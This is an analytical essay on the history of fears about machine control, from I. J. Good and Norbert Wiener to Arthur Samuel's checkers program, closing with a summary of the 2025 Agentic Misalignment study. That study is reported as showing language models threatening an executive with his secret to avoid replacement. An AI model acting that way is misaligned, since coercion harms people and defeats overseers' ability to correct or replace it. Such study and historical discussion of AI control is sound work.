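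Another assumption is that the machine will agree to design a better one. Good thought a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. That would keep the intelligence explosion going, but a selfish machine with permission to grow is more alarming than one that refuses to design its successor. Good treated the selfishness as an obstacle to progress and did not pursue it further.

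### Redundant people and docile machines

In 1962 Good wrote that scientists "might have to take a back seat" and that low-grade robots designed by the main machines would cause unemployment. He also expected the end of disease to cause overpopulation. The machines would have to propose political and economic remedies for the problems they had created. The robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be in the main machines, so anyone who lost control of the main machines would also lose control of the robots.

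Good answered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain by pointing out that a homing missile already behaves as if it had them. He wanted the machines "properly 'motivated'", and he eventually wanted only one, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and "presumably decide to connect themselves together", joking, "Oracles of the world unite!" But two machines that could settle the Cold War by merging would be making the most important decision in the world themselves, and Good gave no reason why the merged machine would obey the United Nations.

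Good began his 1965 paper with the sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes him to mean that people faced problems too hard for them, such as the nuclear arms race and pollution, and needed better thinking to solve them. This is a reasonable guess, because Good wrote in the same paper that the machines would create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". But the hope that cleverer machines would help does not show that people could not survive without them. Nuclear war was a real danger in 1965, but governments could also reduce it by treaty.

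The same paper says that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, on what became Good's best-known condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1959 people were to give the machine its aim, but here they have to ask the machine how to control it. The plan is coherent, because a machine might be cooperative at first and then explain how to keep it that way. But people would have to solve part of the problem beforehand. If the machine isn't docile, its advice about control is worthless, and people may be unable to tell good advice from bad because they don't already know the answer. Its successors would also have to be docile, and by Good's own account machines would design them.

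Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it "curious" that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He also wrote that people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

### Did Good change his mind?

By 1970 Good was considering a world in which people had become redundant and then extinct. The main evidence that he came to expect such an outcome is a third-person biography he wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for one. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and later gave Barrat a copy of the biography.

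In it Good quotes his opening sentence from 1965, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He explains that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and adds that he thinks people are lemmings.

This is one unpublished document, written playfully, and Good says only that he "suspects". It reached the public through a writer who was convinced that the explosion would end badly. But the correction refers to a particular sentence and comes with a reason, so it is hard to dismiss as a joke. Good did not withdraw the explosion argument, though he gave up the hope that people could manage the results. In 1962 he had imagined American and Russian machines ending the rivalry between their countries, and by 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would stop anyone from holding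 the machines back.

Barrat had counted Good among the optimists and calls this a U-turn. The change was smaller than that, since Good had already in 1959 named extermination as one of two possible outcomes.

### Who was content to be replaced?

The answer depends on what replacement means. A scientist can accept that machines will do his job, or that they will govern, without accepting that people should die out.

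Turing accepted that machines would take over people's work. In the 1947 lecture he said that the calculator would in time take over "the functions both of masters and of servants", and he saw a danger that the masters would prevent it. In 1962 Good was equally relaxed about scientists taking a back seat to machines. Proudfoot thinks that Turing "seemed almost to welcome" the humbling of the human race as well. That goes a little beyond the BBC talk, in which Turing says the prospect is unpleasant and does not say that people deserve it.

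In 1952 Warren McCulloch, the American neurophysiologist who helped to found cybernetics, argued that a general-purpose computer joined to an assembling machine could pick up parts from its surroundings, build a copy of itself and give the copy its program. If it could also learn, it could build machines better adapted to their environment than it was. This anticipates part of Good's argument by seven years and bears directly on whether machines could do without human builders. McCulloch has a reputation for welcoming the machines as successors, but this argument was only about what machines could do, and a scientist could make it while dreading the result. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took machine intelligence just as seriously and in 1953 called Butler's machine chapters "disturbingly prophetic". In 1970 a magazine reported Marvin Minsky of M.I.T. as saying that people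 might be lucky to end up as the machines' pets, which sounds resigned rather than pleased.

Anyone who welcomed machines as successors would have to explain why they were worth having in our place, and intelligence alone seems a poor reason. If the machines felt nothing, the world they inherited would contain a great deal of science but nobody to enjoy it. Turing conceded in 1950 that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before asking whether machines could think. Good went only as far as saying that "perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all".

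## How did Norbert Wiener turn the fear into a problem of control?

Norbert Wiener asked whether people could correct a machine in time after starting it. He thought they might fail even if the machine was much less intelligent than they were. His question was narrower than that of Turing and Good, who wondered what would happen once machines were cleverer than people.

Wiener came to the problem of control gradually. In the early 1950s he wrote that the danger lay in what people did with machines. In a December 1959 lecture he said "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler", in which machines dominate people, was coming "nearer and nearer".

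### What Wiener thought in the early 1950s

In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the Paris newspaper Le Monde. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would collect figures on production, markets and public opinion, treat politics as a game in the mathematical sense, and work out the State's best move. He doubted that anyone would build it soon, because people change the rules of politics as they go along. As an example, he cited the Gallup Poll's failure to predict that year's American election.

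Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and replied that there was no danger of such a machine taking control by itself. He wrote that it was too crude to show "a one-thousandth part" of a human being's independent purpose. He feared instead that one person or group would use it to control everybody else, or that politicians would govern by methods as indifferent to people as a machine's. He thought this was the real meaning of Butler's warning, but added that "we must not take Butler's foresight too seriously", since nobody in Butler's time could understand how automata behave.

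These lines come from the revised edition of 1954. The first edition had an angrier tone, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), quotes its warning of a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on the governing machine. Even there, the threat comes from the people who hold power.

Wiener's "The Future of Automatic Machinery", from the same period, was calmer still. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, reviewed it decades later under the same title. Samuel (1981) quotes Wiener as saying that the dangers of the machine were "not those of an independent will" but came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel dated this view to 1952 and traced it to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited because they were so bulky compared with the brain. In a revised version of the review,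 Samuel (1981) added that Wiener had denied that machines would soon transcribe speech or translate between languages without human help.

It suited Samuel to make Wiener's early views sound sensible and his later ones wild. He had published a reply to Wiener in 1960, and in 1981 he still described Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession". But the quoted words are Wiener's own, and they agree with the book.

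### What had changed by 1959

Wiener was already warning about badly chosen wishes in 1949, when he drafted an essay on the machine age for The New York Times, which never printed it. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on old fears of new technology, quotes his prediction that machines would do what people ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He repeated the warning in his 1954 book, writing that a machine that cannot learn will carry out an order literally, while one that can learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have.

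Wiener had also worked out how learning could divert a machine from its intended task. If a designer builds the rules of chess into a machine as constraints that learning cannot alter, it will still be playing chess however much it improves its tactics. But if the rules are only habits that learning can alter, Wiener warned, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something entirely different.

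Wiener had brought up Butler with some urgency before 1959. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he calls the dominance of machines "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". There he was writing about mechanical slaves that would do people's labour, so the problem was what would become of the workers. In 1959 he was talking about people losing control of the machines.

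Both the machines and Wiener's argument had changed by 1959. In the 1954 book, Wiener thought the time "not yet ripe" for a chess machine that learned. Five years later, Samuel's checkers program was learning and had beaten Samuel. Wiener had also begun to ask whether a machine would finish acting before people understood what it was doing. The danger of a tyrant with a governing machine is that he gets what he wants. The speed argument also covers an owner who means no harm and is paying attention.

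In 1954 Wiener gave Butler's ignorance of automata as a reason to discount his warning. In 1960 he again pointed out how different the machines of Butler's day had been, but this time he concluded that the new machines were more hazardous, because they involved some thinking and communication whereas the old ones "involved only power". He still did not credit any machine with a will of its own, so he changed his mind less than Samuel's account suggests.

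### The argument of 1960

Wiener gave the lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* printed it the following May. He began with an opinion he often heard, that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody hasn't put in. People concluded from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener rejected both ideas, and Samuel defended them in his reply.

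Wiener conceded that perhaps people could "sooner or later" understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they might need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish its task, and their criticism would then come too late to matter. The machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than people for this to happen. A driver who sees a wall may know exactly what to do and still hit it, because the car covers the distance before he can react.

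Learning makes the delay worse. Wiener described skill at a game as a series of levels. At the lowest level, a player chooses moves by some policy, and at the next he looks back over many games to decide which policy works. Above that, he decides how much of the past still counts, since old games may teach him little once styles of play have changed. In Wiener's example, Nelson could take bold risks at sea because he had judged from the record how inexperienced the continental navies were. Machines with a fixed policy worked only at the lowest level, but engineers were beginning to build machines that improved their policy. Wiener expected the brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least", though that level might keep moving upwards.

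As machines climb these levels, he argued, their designers and operators lose track of "many of the stages" by which the machines reach their conclusions. Samuel could have checked the arithmetic behind a single move of his program, but to find out why it weighted the pieces as it did, he would have had to go back through the games it had learned from. He could have done that eventually, but not while an opponent was waiting for a move.

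Wiener treated human action as feedback, which requires both the power to change the course of events and the information that a change is needed. He compared the lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nerves. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he gets no signals from them about his position or whether he is about to fall, so he cannot stand up. In the same way, a person with his hand on a working switch may not know "until too late" when to turn the machine off.

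This is a good reply to the common argument that people can always switch a machine off, because it accepts that they can. But it applies only when the machine does its damage before anyone can see it. If the harm is visible at once and can be undone, a slow operator is good enough.

### The bottle factory in numbers

Wiener gave no figures for his bottle factory, whose owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. The figures below are invented, to show what speed does. If the factory makes *m* bottles a day and sells *s*, and the owner takes *d* days to find out and stop it, the unsold stock is

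*U* = (*m* − *s*) × *d*

If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, sells 6,000, and runs for 180 days before the owner stops it, the unsold stock is 4,000 × 180 = 720,000 bottles, or four months' sales. If it runs ten times as fast, with the same sales and the same delay, the stock is (100,000 − 6,000) × 180 = 16,920,000 bottles, or nearly eight years' sales.

The factory runs ten times faster, but the surplus grows more than twenty-three times, because sales used to absorb most of the output and now absorb very little of it. To keep the loss to the original 720,000 bottles, the owner would have to stop the faster factory in under eight days. Wiener wrote that understanding should develop *pari passu*, at an equal pace, with the machine's performance, but even that would not be enough here. An owner who also became ten times quicker and stopped the factory after 18 days would be left with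 1,692,000 bottles, more than twice the original surplus.

The loss in this calculation does not depend on the factory's attitude toward people, and it would be no greater if the machine despised its owner.

The obvious remedy is to make the factory stop by itself when the warehouse holds a month's sales. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), a short book about cybernetics and religion, Wiener accepted that such "failsafe" devices are useful against a danger that people already understand. But he argued that they are of very little use against one that nobody has recognised, and that dangers to the whole human race "do not bear a label on their face". His argument therefore has more force for new machines doing new things than for bottle factories, since everyone knows that warehouses fill up.

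### Wishes and war games

Wiener's other examples come from stories about magic. In Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy sets a broom to fetching water and cannot remember the words that stop it, which is the same problem as in the bottle factory. W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* illustrates a different problem. A father is given a talisman that grants three wishes, and he asks it for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives, tells the family that the machinery has killed him, and offers them £200 in sympathy. The parents wish their son back, then use the third wish to send away the ghost that knocks at the door.

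A switch would not have helped this family, because they got exactly what they asked for. Their mistake was leaving out a condition so obvious that they never thought to mention it.

People can make the same mistake with learning machines. Wiener pointed out in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a machine can learn only if someone gives it a test of merit to score better on. Supplying the test is easy in checkers, because it is clear who has won. Without a test there is nothing to learn, as in the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules.

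War has no such agreed test, and it was the case that worried Wiener most. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help to decide when to launch atomic weapons. They would have to learn from war games, with rules for winning written by people, because enough real atomic wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". He was more explicit in the book, where he warned that the machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

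Wiener also saw why planners might leave things out. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had atomic weapons, so all estimates of the damage were guesses, and those who guessed low could look patriotic. If atomic war was simply self-destructive, the generals and the missile companies would lose much of their purpose. The motive is plausible, but Wiener had no direct evidence that anyone was building such a machine. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were "toying with the idea".

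Wiener brought the two problems together in the sentence from 1960 that later writers quote most often. If people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, then they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition matters because people have to get the goal right beforehand only if they can't see what the machine is doing and stop it in time. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

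### The clever slave

One part of the 1960 article does suggest a machine that opposes its owner. Wiener wrote that slavery is both cruel and self-contradictory. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and subservient, so that he will obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a learned Greek slave who ended up directing a duller Roman master. He wrote that as machines came to work at a higher level, the domination Butler foresaw would come closer in the same way.

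Wiener made the point more strongly in another 1960 text, a contribution to a philosophical conference, which Harris (2022) quotes in *The History of AI Rights Research*. He wrote that the more intelligent a slave is, the more he will "insist on his own way of doing things", and to that extent he stops being a slave. Wiener set aside the cruelty of slavery because he did not suppose that people would feel any moral responsibility for a machine's welfare.

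The comparison with a Greek slave is the weakest part of Wiener's case. A slave had wishes before anyone bought him, and his intelligence helped him act on them, but intelligence does not give a machine wishes. A more modest claim holds up. Anyone who wants help from a mind better than his own must let it choose the methods, because he would not need the help if he could dictate every step. Samuel lost control of his checkers program's play in this sense, though its goal was still to win.

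### Whose fault would it be?

In February 1964, the year Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report interviewed him for *Machines Smarter Than Men?* and asked whether he agreed that people would build machines smarter than themselves. Wiener answered that if the man isn't smarter than the machine, then it's just too bad. "But that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." He called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". Machines would not declare war, he said, unless people created "a setup by which they will".

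Wiener attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness". *God and Golem, Inc.* describes this lazy person as a "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they are free of human unreliability. Wiener suspected that the gadget worshiper also wanted to let a device take the blame for a terrible decision, and compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. The gadget worshiper wants a subordinate who never talks back, and Wiener saw the robots in *R.U.R.* as such subordinates.

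In the interview, Wiener seems to return to his view of the early 1950s, blaming people for everything. The interview is also less convincing than the lecture in one respect, because "suicide" fits a government that knowingly hands its missiles to a computer but not the bottle manufacturer, who doesn't want to go bankrupt and lacks the information that would save him. In 1964 Wiener said that people who treat machines as an extension of their own powers can keep them under control, but by his own argument of 1960, such people might still discover a problem too late.

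In the same issue, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at M.I.T., held a simpler version of the view. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. But a knife stops when the hand stops, so the comparison leaves out what Wiener had added to the subject, the idea of a tool that keeps going by itself, faster than its user can follow.

### What Wiener proposed

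Wiener did not propose to stop building these machines. He told U.S. News & World Report that people could not unlearn how to build them, any more than Adam and Eve could return the fruit. But people could still decide not to use them in a particular case, and he pointed out that a country that makes a new weapon does not have to use it immediately.

For atomic weapons, Wiener wanted machines that would predict what would happen if people pushed the button under many different circumstances and, above all, identify when they should not push it. Others were asking for machines that would determine when to push it. In Wiener's approach, people would still make the decision and could use the machine's speed beforehand. But they would need time to read the results, which they might not have in a missile attack.

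Wiener worked out one proposal in more detail, for machine translation. A translating machine could learn only if it had a test of good translation, and he did not believe that linguists could write one as a set of rules. So he suggested that an expert human translator teach the machine through exercises and criticism, as a schoolteacher does. This partly avoids the problem of the monkey's paw, because the critic only has to recognise a bad result, and nobody has to state the whole wish in advance. The method suits translation, where a bad sentence does little harm if someone catches it, but it would not suit atomic war.

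The 1960 article ends with a slower process, the development of science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. A scientist cannot wait for the consequences of his work to appear, so he has to imagine them. Wiener thought it naive to assume that "the faster we rush ahead" with new powers, the better. This is sound advice, but it gives engineers little practical guidance.

### How later writers have read him

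AI safety researchers have taken up the 1960 article mainly for its sentence about purpose. They use the term "alignment problem", or "value alignment", for the difficulty of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took the title of his essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" from Wiener's sentence. The essay appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of responses to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Other writers have cited the war game and the monkey's paw as early examples of how much people leave out of a simple request. Wiener's wish for machines that report consequences without pushing the button also resembles later proposals for AI systems that advise people but do not act.

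Some of these writers also fear that a capable machine would resist being switched off, which goes beyond Wiener's concern. In the bottle factory and the war game, people fail to stop the machine because they notice too late or asked for the wrong thing, and the machine does not resist.

Pinker, in an essay for the same collection, disagreed with the alarm. One of his objections is that the fear of takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, he argues, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People compete for dominance because natural selection gave them that drive, and machines have no such history. This is a serious objection to the claim that machines would choose to dispose of people, and it also weakens Wiener's comparison with the slave. It doesn't affect the bottle factory example, which doesn't depend on the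 factory wanting anything.

Pinker also calls stories about literal-minded machines "self-refuting". They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its users meant, although working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

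Pinker's point about the stupid machine is hard to reconcile with his first objection. If being smart differs from wanting something, then a machine can understand what its owner meant and still not be trying to do it. A swindler understands his victim's wishes better than most people do. Pinker could reply that engineers would build the machine to act on what it understood, but they would have to succeed at that, which is the problem Wiener described. Wiener's examples also never needed a brilliant machine, only something like a factory that counts bottles.

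The point about the foolish engineers is stronger. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accident figures and changed the rules and the designs. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, with society correcting itself, and it is good evidence that people usually check the results when they run dangerous machines. Wiener tended to write as if factory owners had no accountants or inspectors to check on them.

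Pessimists Archive goes further and treats the matter as settled because Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". But most were conditional. He wrote that disaster would follow if people both gave up the ability to intervene and chose the wrong goal. The absence of an atomic war does not show what would have happened if a government had let a learning machine decide when to fight one.

Accident statistics also require that accidents happen and that people survive to count them. Transport became safer because each crash killed relatively few people and engineers could learn from it. Wiener's war game allows no such gradual learning, because the first real test of a machine programmed to fight an atomic war would be the war itself.

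## Could a machine have purposes its makers did not give it?

Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after the journal printed Wiener's article, and called his reply a refutation. Wiener's best example of a machine that had escaped its maker's control was the checkers program Samuel himself had written at I.B.M., but Samuel thought the program supported his own view.

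### Samuel's refutation

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of the reply, which reasons as follows:

1. Nothing comes out of a machine that somebody has not put in, unless the machine malfunctions.
2. So any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules he wrote.
3. So a machine has no will.

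Samuel also wrote that a machine "is not a genie". Wiener had cited the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who frees a genie and finds that it has sworn to destroy him.

The opening claim is true if it means that a computer's output follows from its program and data, and Wiener did not dispute that. It is false, even for a desk calculator, if it means that the output holds nothing its makers did not already know. A clerk who multiplies two seven-figure numbers doesn't know the answer until the machine prints it. The first reading shows that machines aren't magic, but Samuel needed something closer to the second to show that they could not surprise their makers.

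Samuel concluded that a machine has no will because its intentions come from people. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that man's will is an illusion and his actions "as mechanical as the machine's". He seems to have thought nobody would accept either, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the Logic Theory Program, held something close to the second view. Burck reports that they considered a man exactly as determinate as a computer, since his genes program him at birth and experience programs him after that. If they were right, Samuel's argument would also show that people have no purposes of their own, because those purposes come from their parents and genes.

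People may have a kind of will that machines lack, but a machine without one can still pursue a goal against somebody's wishes, as a homing missile does.

### What he said in 1964 and 1981

Four years later, in *Fortune*, Samuel predicted programs that would rewrite their own rules, rewrite the way they rewrote them, program other machines and design more powerful ones. He insisted that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how, which would require people to understand more than they did. He concluded that man, as "the great originator", would stay on top.

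Samuel's conclusion depends on that claim about understanding. He told *Fortune* that people's ability to control a mechanical brain would grow to the extent that their understanding grew. Wiener could have agreed with this, but the two men disagreed about whether understanding would keep pace with the machines. Samuel assumed it would because he thought nobody could build such a machine without understanding it.

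Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine that was as complex as the brain and would act independently of people. Engineers might build one by copying nerve cells and letting the connections between them adjust themselves, as the Perceptron did. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

By 1981 Samuel thought events had settled the argument. He called Wiener's later worry "almost paranoid" and wrote that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981). He granted that computers had become far more complex than Wiener expected in 1952, and that they would soon handle many tasks once thought to be man's. But he held that the dangers still came from human stupidity, not from an independent will in the machines. In one draft of the comments, he accused people who followed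 Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

The trouble with this verdict is that Wiener's later fears were about learning machines, and hardly any existed in 1981. Samuel himself complained about this in a 1983 draft talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, where he repeated a handbook's judgement that learning was in general "not noticeable" in artificial intelligence systems. He also admitted that he had "completely missed the mark" in 1964, when he predicted that computers would learn from experience and converse freely with people by 1984. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but almost none of them were the kind of machine Wiener warned about.

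### How the checkers program learned

Samuel's checkers program is a fair test of his reasoning because it did learn and he published a full account of it. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (July 1959) that the program looked at least three moves ahead and then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program.

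The program scored a position with a weighted sum of 16 features at a time, chosen from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, such as freedom to move and control of the centre. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad for the side that had it.

Wiener described the program as stopping now and then to go over its past games, but the paper describes a quicker process. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the board at its previous move with the score it reached by looking ahead from the present position. The later score took in more of the game, so the program treated any difference as an error in the earlier one. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it deserved less.

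For each feature the program kept a number *C* between −1 and 1, which recorded how reliably that feature had pointed the same way as the correction. Early in learning, each new result moved *C* one sixteenth of the way towards +1 if the feature had pointed the right way, or towards −1 if it had not:

*C*(new) = *C* + (±1 − *C*)/16

The feature with the largest *C* received the maximum weight. If its *C* was at least *n* times another feature's but less than *n* + 1 times, its weight was 2ⁿ times the other's.

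In an invented example, mobility has *C* = 0.60 and the maximum weight, 16, while centre control has *C* = 0.20. The ratio of the two *C* values is 3, so centre control gets a weight of 16 ÷ 8 = 2. The program then turns out to have undervalued a position in which it held the centre but had less freedom to move than its opponent. Centre control's *C* rises to 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25, and mobility's falls to 0.60 − 1.60/16 = 0.50. The ratio is now 2, so the weight of centre control doubles to 16 ÷ 4 = 4.

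That is enough to change the program's play. Say it must choose between two moves that leave the pieces level:

| Move | Lead in mobility | Lead in centre control | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Before the correction, Samuel's program would have played A, and now it plays B. Samuel wrote the rule for correcting the weights, but the preference for B came from the game.

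To learn without a human opponent, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to move it off what was probably the wrong track.

Samuel watched one series of 28 games closely. The program played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so the program then avoided what it had previously favored.

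Samuel's paper says that a program could learn to play checkers better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. Wiener cited the program as dangerously fast, but in a lecture five months after the paper came out he understated its speed, giving the time as 10 to 20 hours. By 1964 the program was beating Samuel consistently.

Beating Samuel was a modest achievement, though. In a draft epilogue to his papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that players well below master level had found weaknesses in a later version and steered it into positions where it did "very badly indeed". He attributed its ability to improve more to brute speed than to the merit of the method. He had also told *Fortune* that the machine won by doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. His modesty about the program's intelligence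 was reasonable, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose argument was about speed.

### Where a goal comes from, and where it leads

Samuel fixed the rule that the program should try to have more pieces than its opponent, and the program could not change this rule by learning. He called it one of the instructions "defining its task". If he had reversed the sign of this rule, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them.

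The program therefore supports Samuel's view of where its goal came from. It never acquired an aim he had not given it, and its design did not allow it to.

A footnote in the same paper is less comforting. The program learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones, and Samuel noticed that it might do this using features unrelated to good play. For instance, it might count the squares on the board. That number never changes, so the scores would agree perfectly, but the program would play no better. Even in a harmless game, a machine could satisfy the test it learned from without doing what its maker wanted. Samuel prevented this with his fixed rule about pieces because he happened to notice the problem.

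Samuel confused the question of where a machine's goal comes from with the question of whether anybody can foresee what pursuing it will involve. He could be certain that his program would try to win without knowing how. In checkers that ignorance does no harm, because winning is all anybody wants from the game and the worst outcome is a defeat. A goal such as raising a company's output is different, because the owner also wants many things he hasn't mentioned.

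The phrase "subsidiary intentions" covers exactly the purposes that worried Wiener. A machine may work out for itself that it needs something in order to do its job. Samuel was right that such an intention derives from the programmer's, but the programmer might not approve of it if he knew. In Wiener's war game, the machine that sacrifices its own country is carrying out an intention derived from its programmers' definition of victory.

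### The obedient slave

Samuel's position was a careful version of a common claim, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called this the obedient slave argument in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. He granted the claim and asked what it rules out. Nobody knows the limit of what people can tell a machine to do, and if they can tell it how to learn or how to design another machine, the claim sets no limit on what the machine might end up doing.

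Samuel's own forecasts in *Fortune* support Armer's point. A machine that follows an instruction to design a stronger machine is obedient, but its instructor may still be unable to predict what the stronger machine will do. In 1983 Samuel still called computers "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them to and told them how.

I. J. Good recalled in 1962 that speakers at meetings on computers had constantly repeated that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. He added that the machines of that time went wrong very often and never did anything intelligent when that happened. He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining those computers to newcomers, but had "begun to wear thin" once programs could play checkers and prove theorems.

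Good's example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. In triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, a schoolbook proof usually adds a line down the middle. The program instead compared the triangle with itself read backwards, as BOA. Both have the same angle at O between equal sides, so they are congruent and the base angles must be equal. He said that some of the machines' proofs were better than any their programmers would have thought of. This one was new to the programmers, but Pappus of Alexandria had found it in the fourth century.

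In a note to the same chapter, Good suggested that people tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. This shrewd remark about how people talk gives a reason for less alarm, because a machine can make judgements in Good's sense, and surprise everyone, without having any aim beyond the one it was built to serve.

### Machines that nobody instructed in detail

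In his 1959 paper, Samuel distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. One, which he used, was to build an organised program for a single task. The other was to let reward and punishment shape a network of connections with no particular design. He thought the network approach might lead to general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use.

Language models, the programs behind present-day chatbots, come from the network approach. Training adjusts billions of connections until the model predicts text well, and further training makes the responses its developers rate highly more likely. The developers choose the text and the ratings, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows and can read only fragments of those rules from its connections.

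In 1983 Samuel told his colleagues that they would not make progress in getting machines to use language until they treated it as a learning problem, since children learn to talk whether or not anybody sets out to teach them. He was right about the method. But in 1964 he had also insisted that people would stay in control of machines because they would have to understand thinking before they could build a machine that did much of it. Engineers turned out to need far less of that understanding than he supposed, so his argument no longer guarantees that people will stay in control, even though language models are not copies of the brain.

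Samuel could still say that people put everything into the model, since its developers told it how to learn and other people wrote what it learned from. That is true in a weak sense of "put in", but it leaves open what such a system will do when its instructions are applied to a situation nobody foresaw.

### Models in simulated companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiment on this question in June 2025. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies. Each model handled the email of an invented firm and had a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industry. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that the firm's new aims conflicted with that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model the same day, and that he had a damaging personal secret. The researchers counted how often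 the model, without being asked to, used the secret to threaten him.

In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the conflict of goals and the plan to replace the model, the misconduct almost disappeared. Instructions not to harm people or exploit personal secrets reduced it but did not end it.

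Most of this fits Samuel's description of subsidiary intentions. The researchers supplied a goal, the executive stood in its way, and the threat was a means of protecting the goal. Some models also made threats when they faced replacement without any conflict of goals, which is harder for him to explain, since no one had instructed them to avoid replacement. He could reply that the purpose still came from people, even though no one chose it, either because a replaced model can't finish the work it was given or because the model was echoing the many stories people have written about employees and machines that resist being replaced.

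Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers conceded much of this. They had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, had put the useful secret where no reader of the emails could miss it, and knew of no such case in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticised research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it to the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to teach apes language. Researchers in those experiments relied on anecdotes and weak controls and described the animals' behaviour in human terms.

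Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55.1 per cent of the runs where its written reasoning stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was a test. This weakens the suggestion that the models were merely playing a part for the experimenters, though a model's statement about its situation does not prove how it reached its response.

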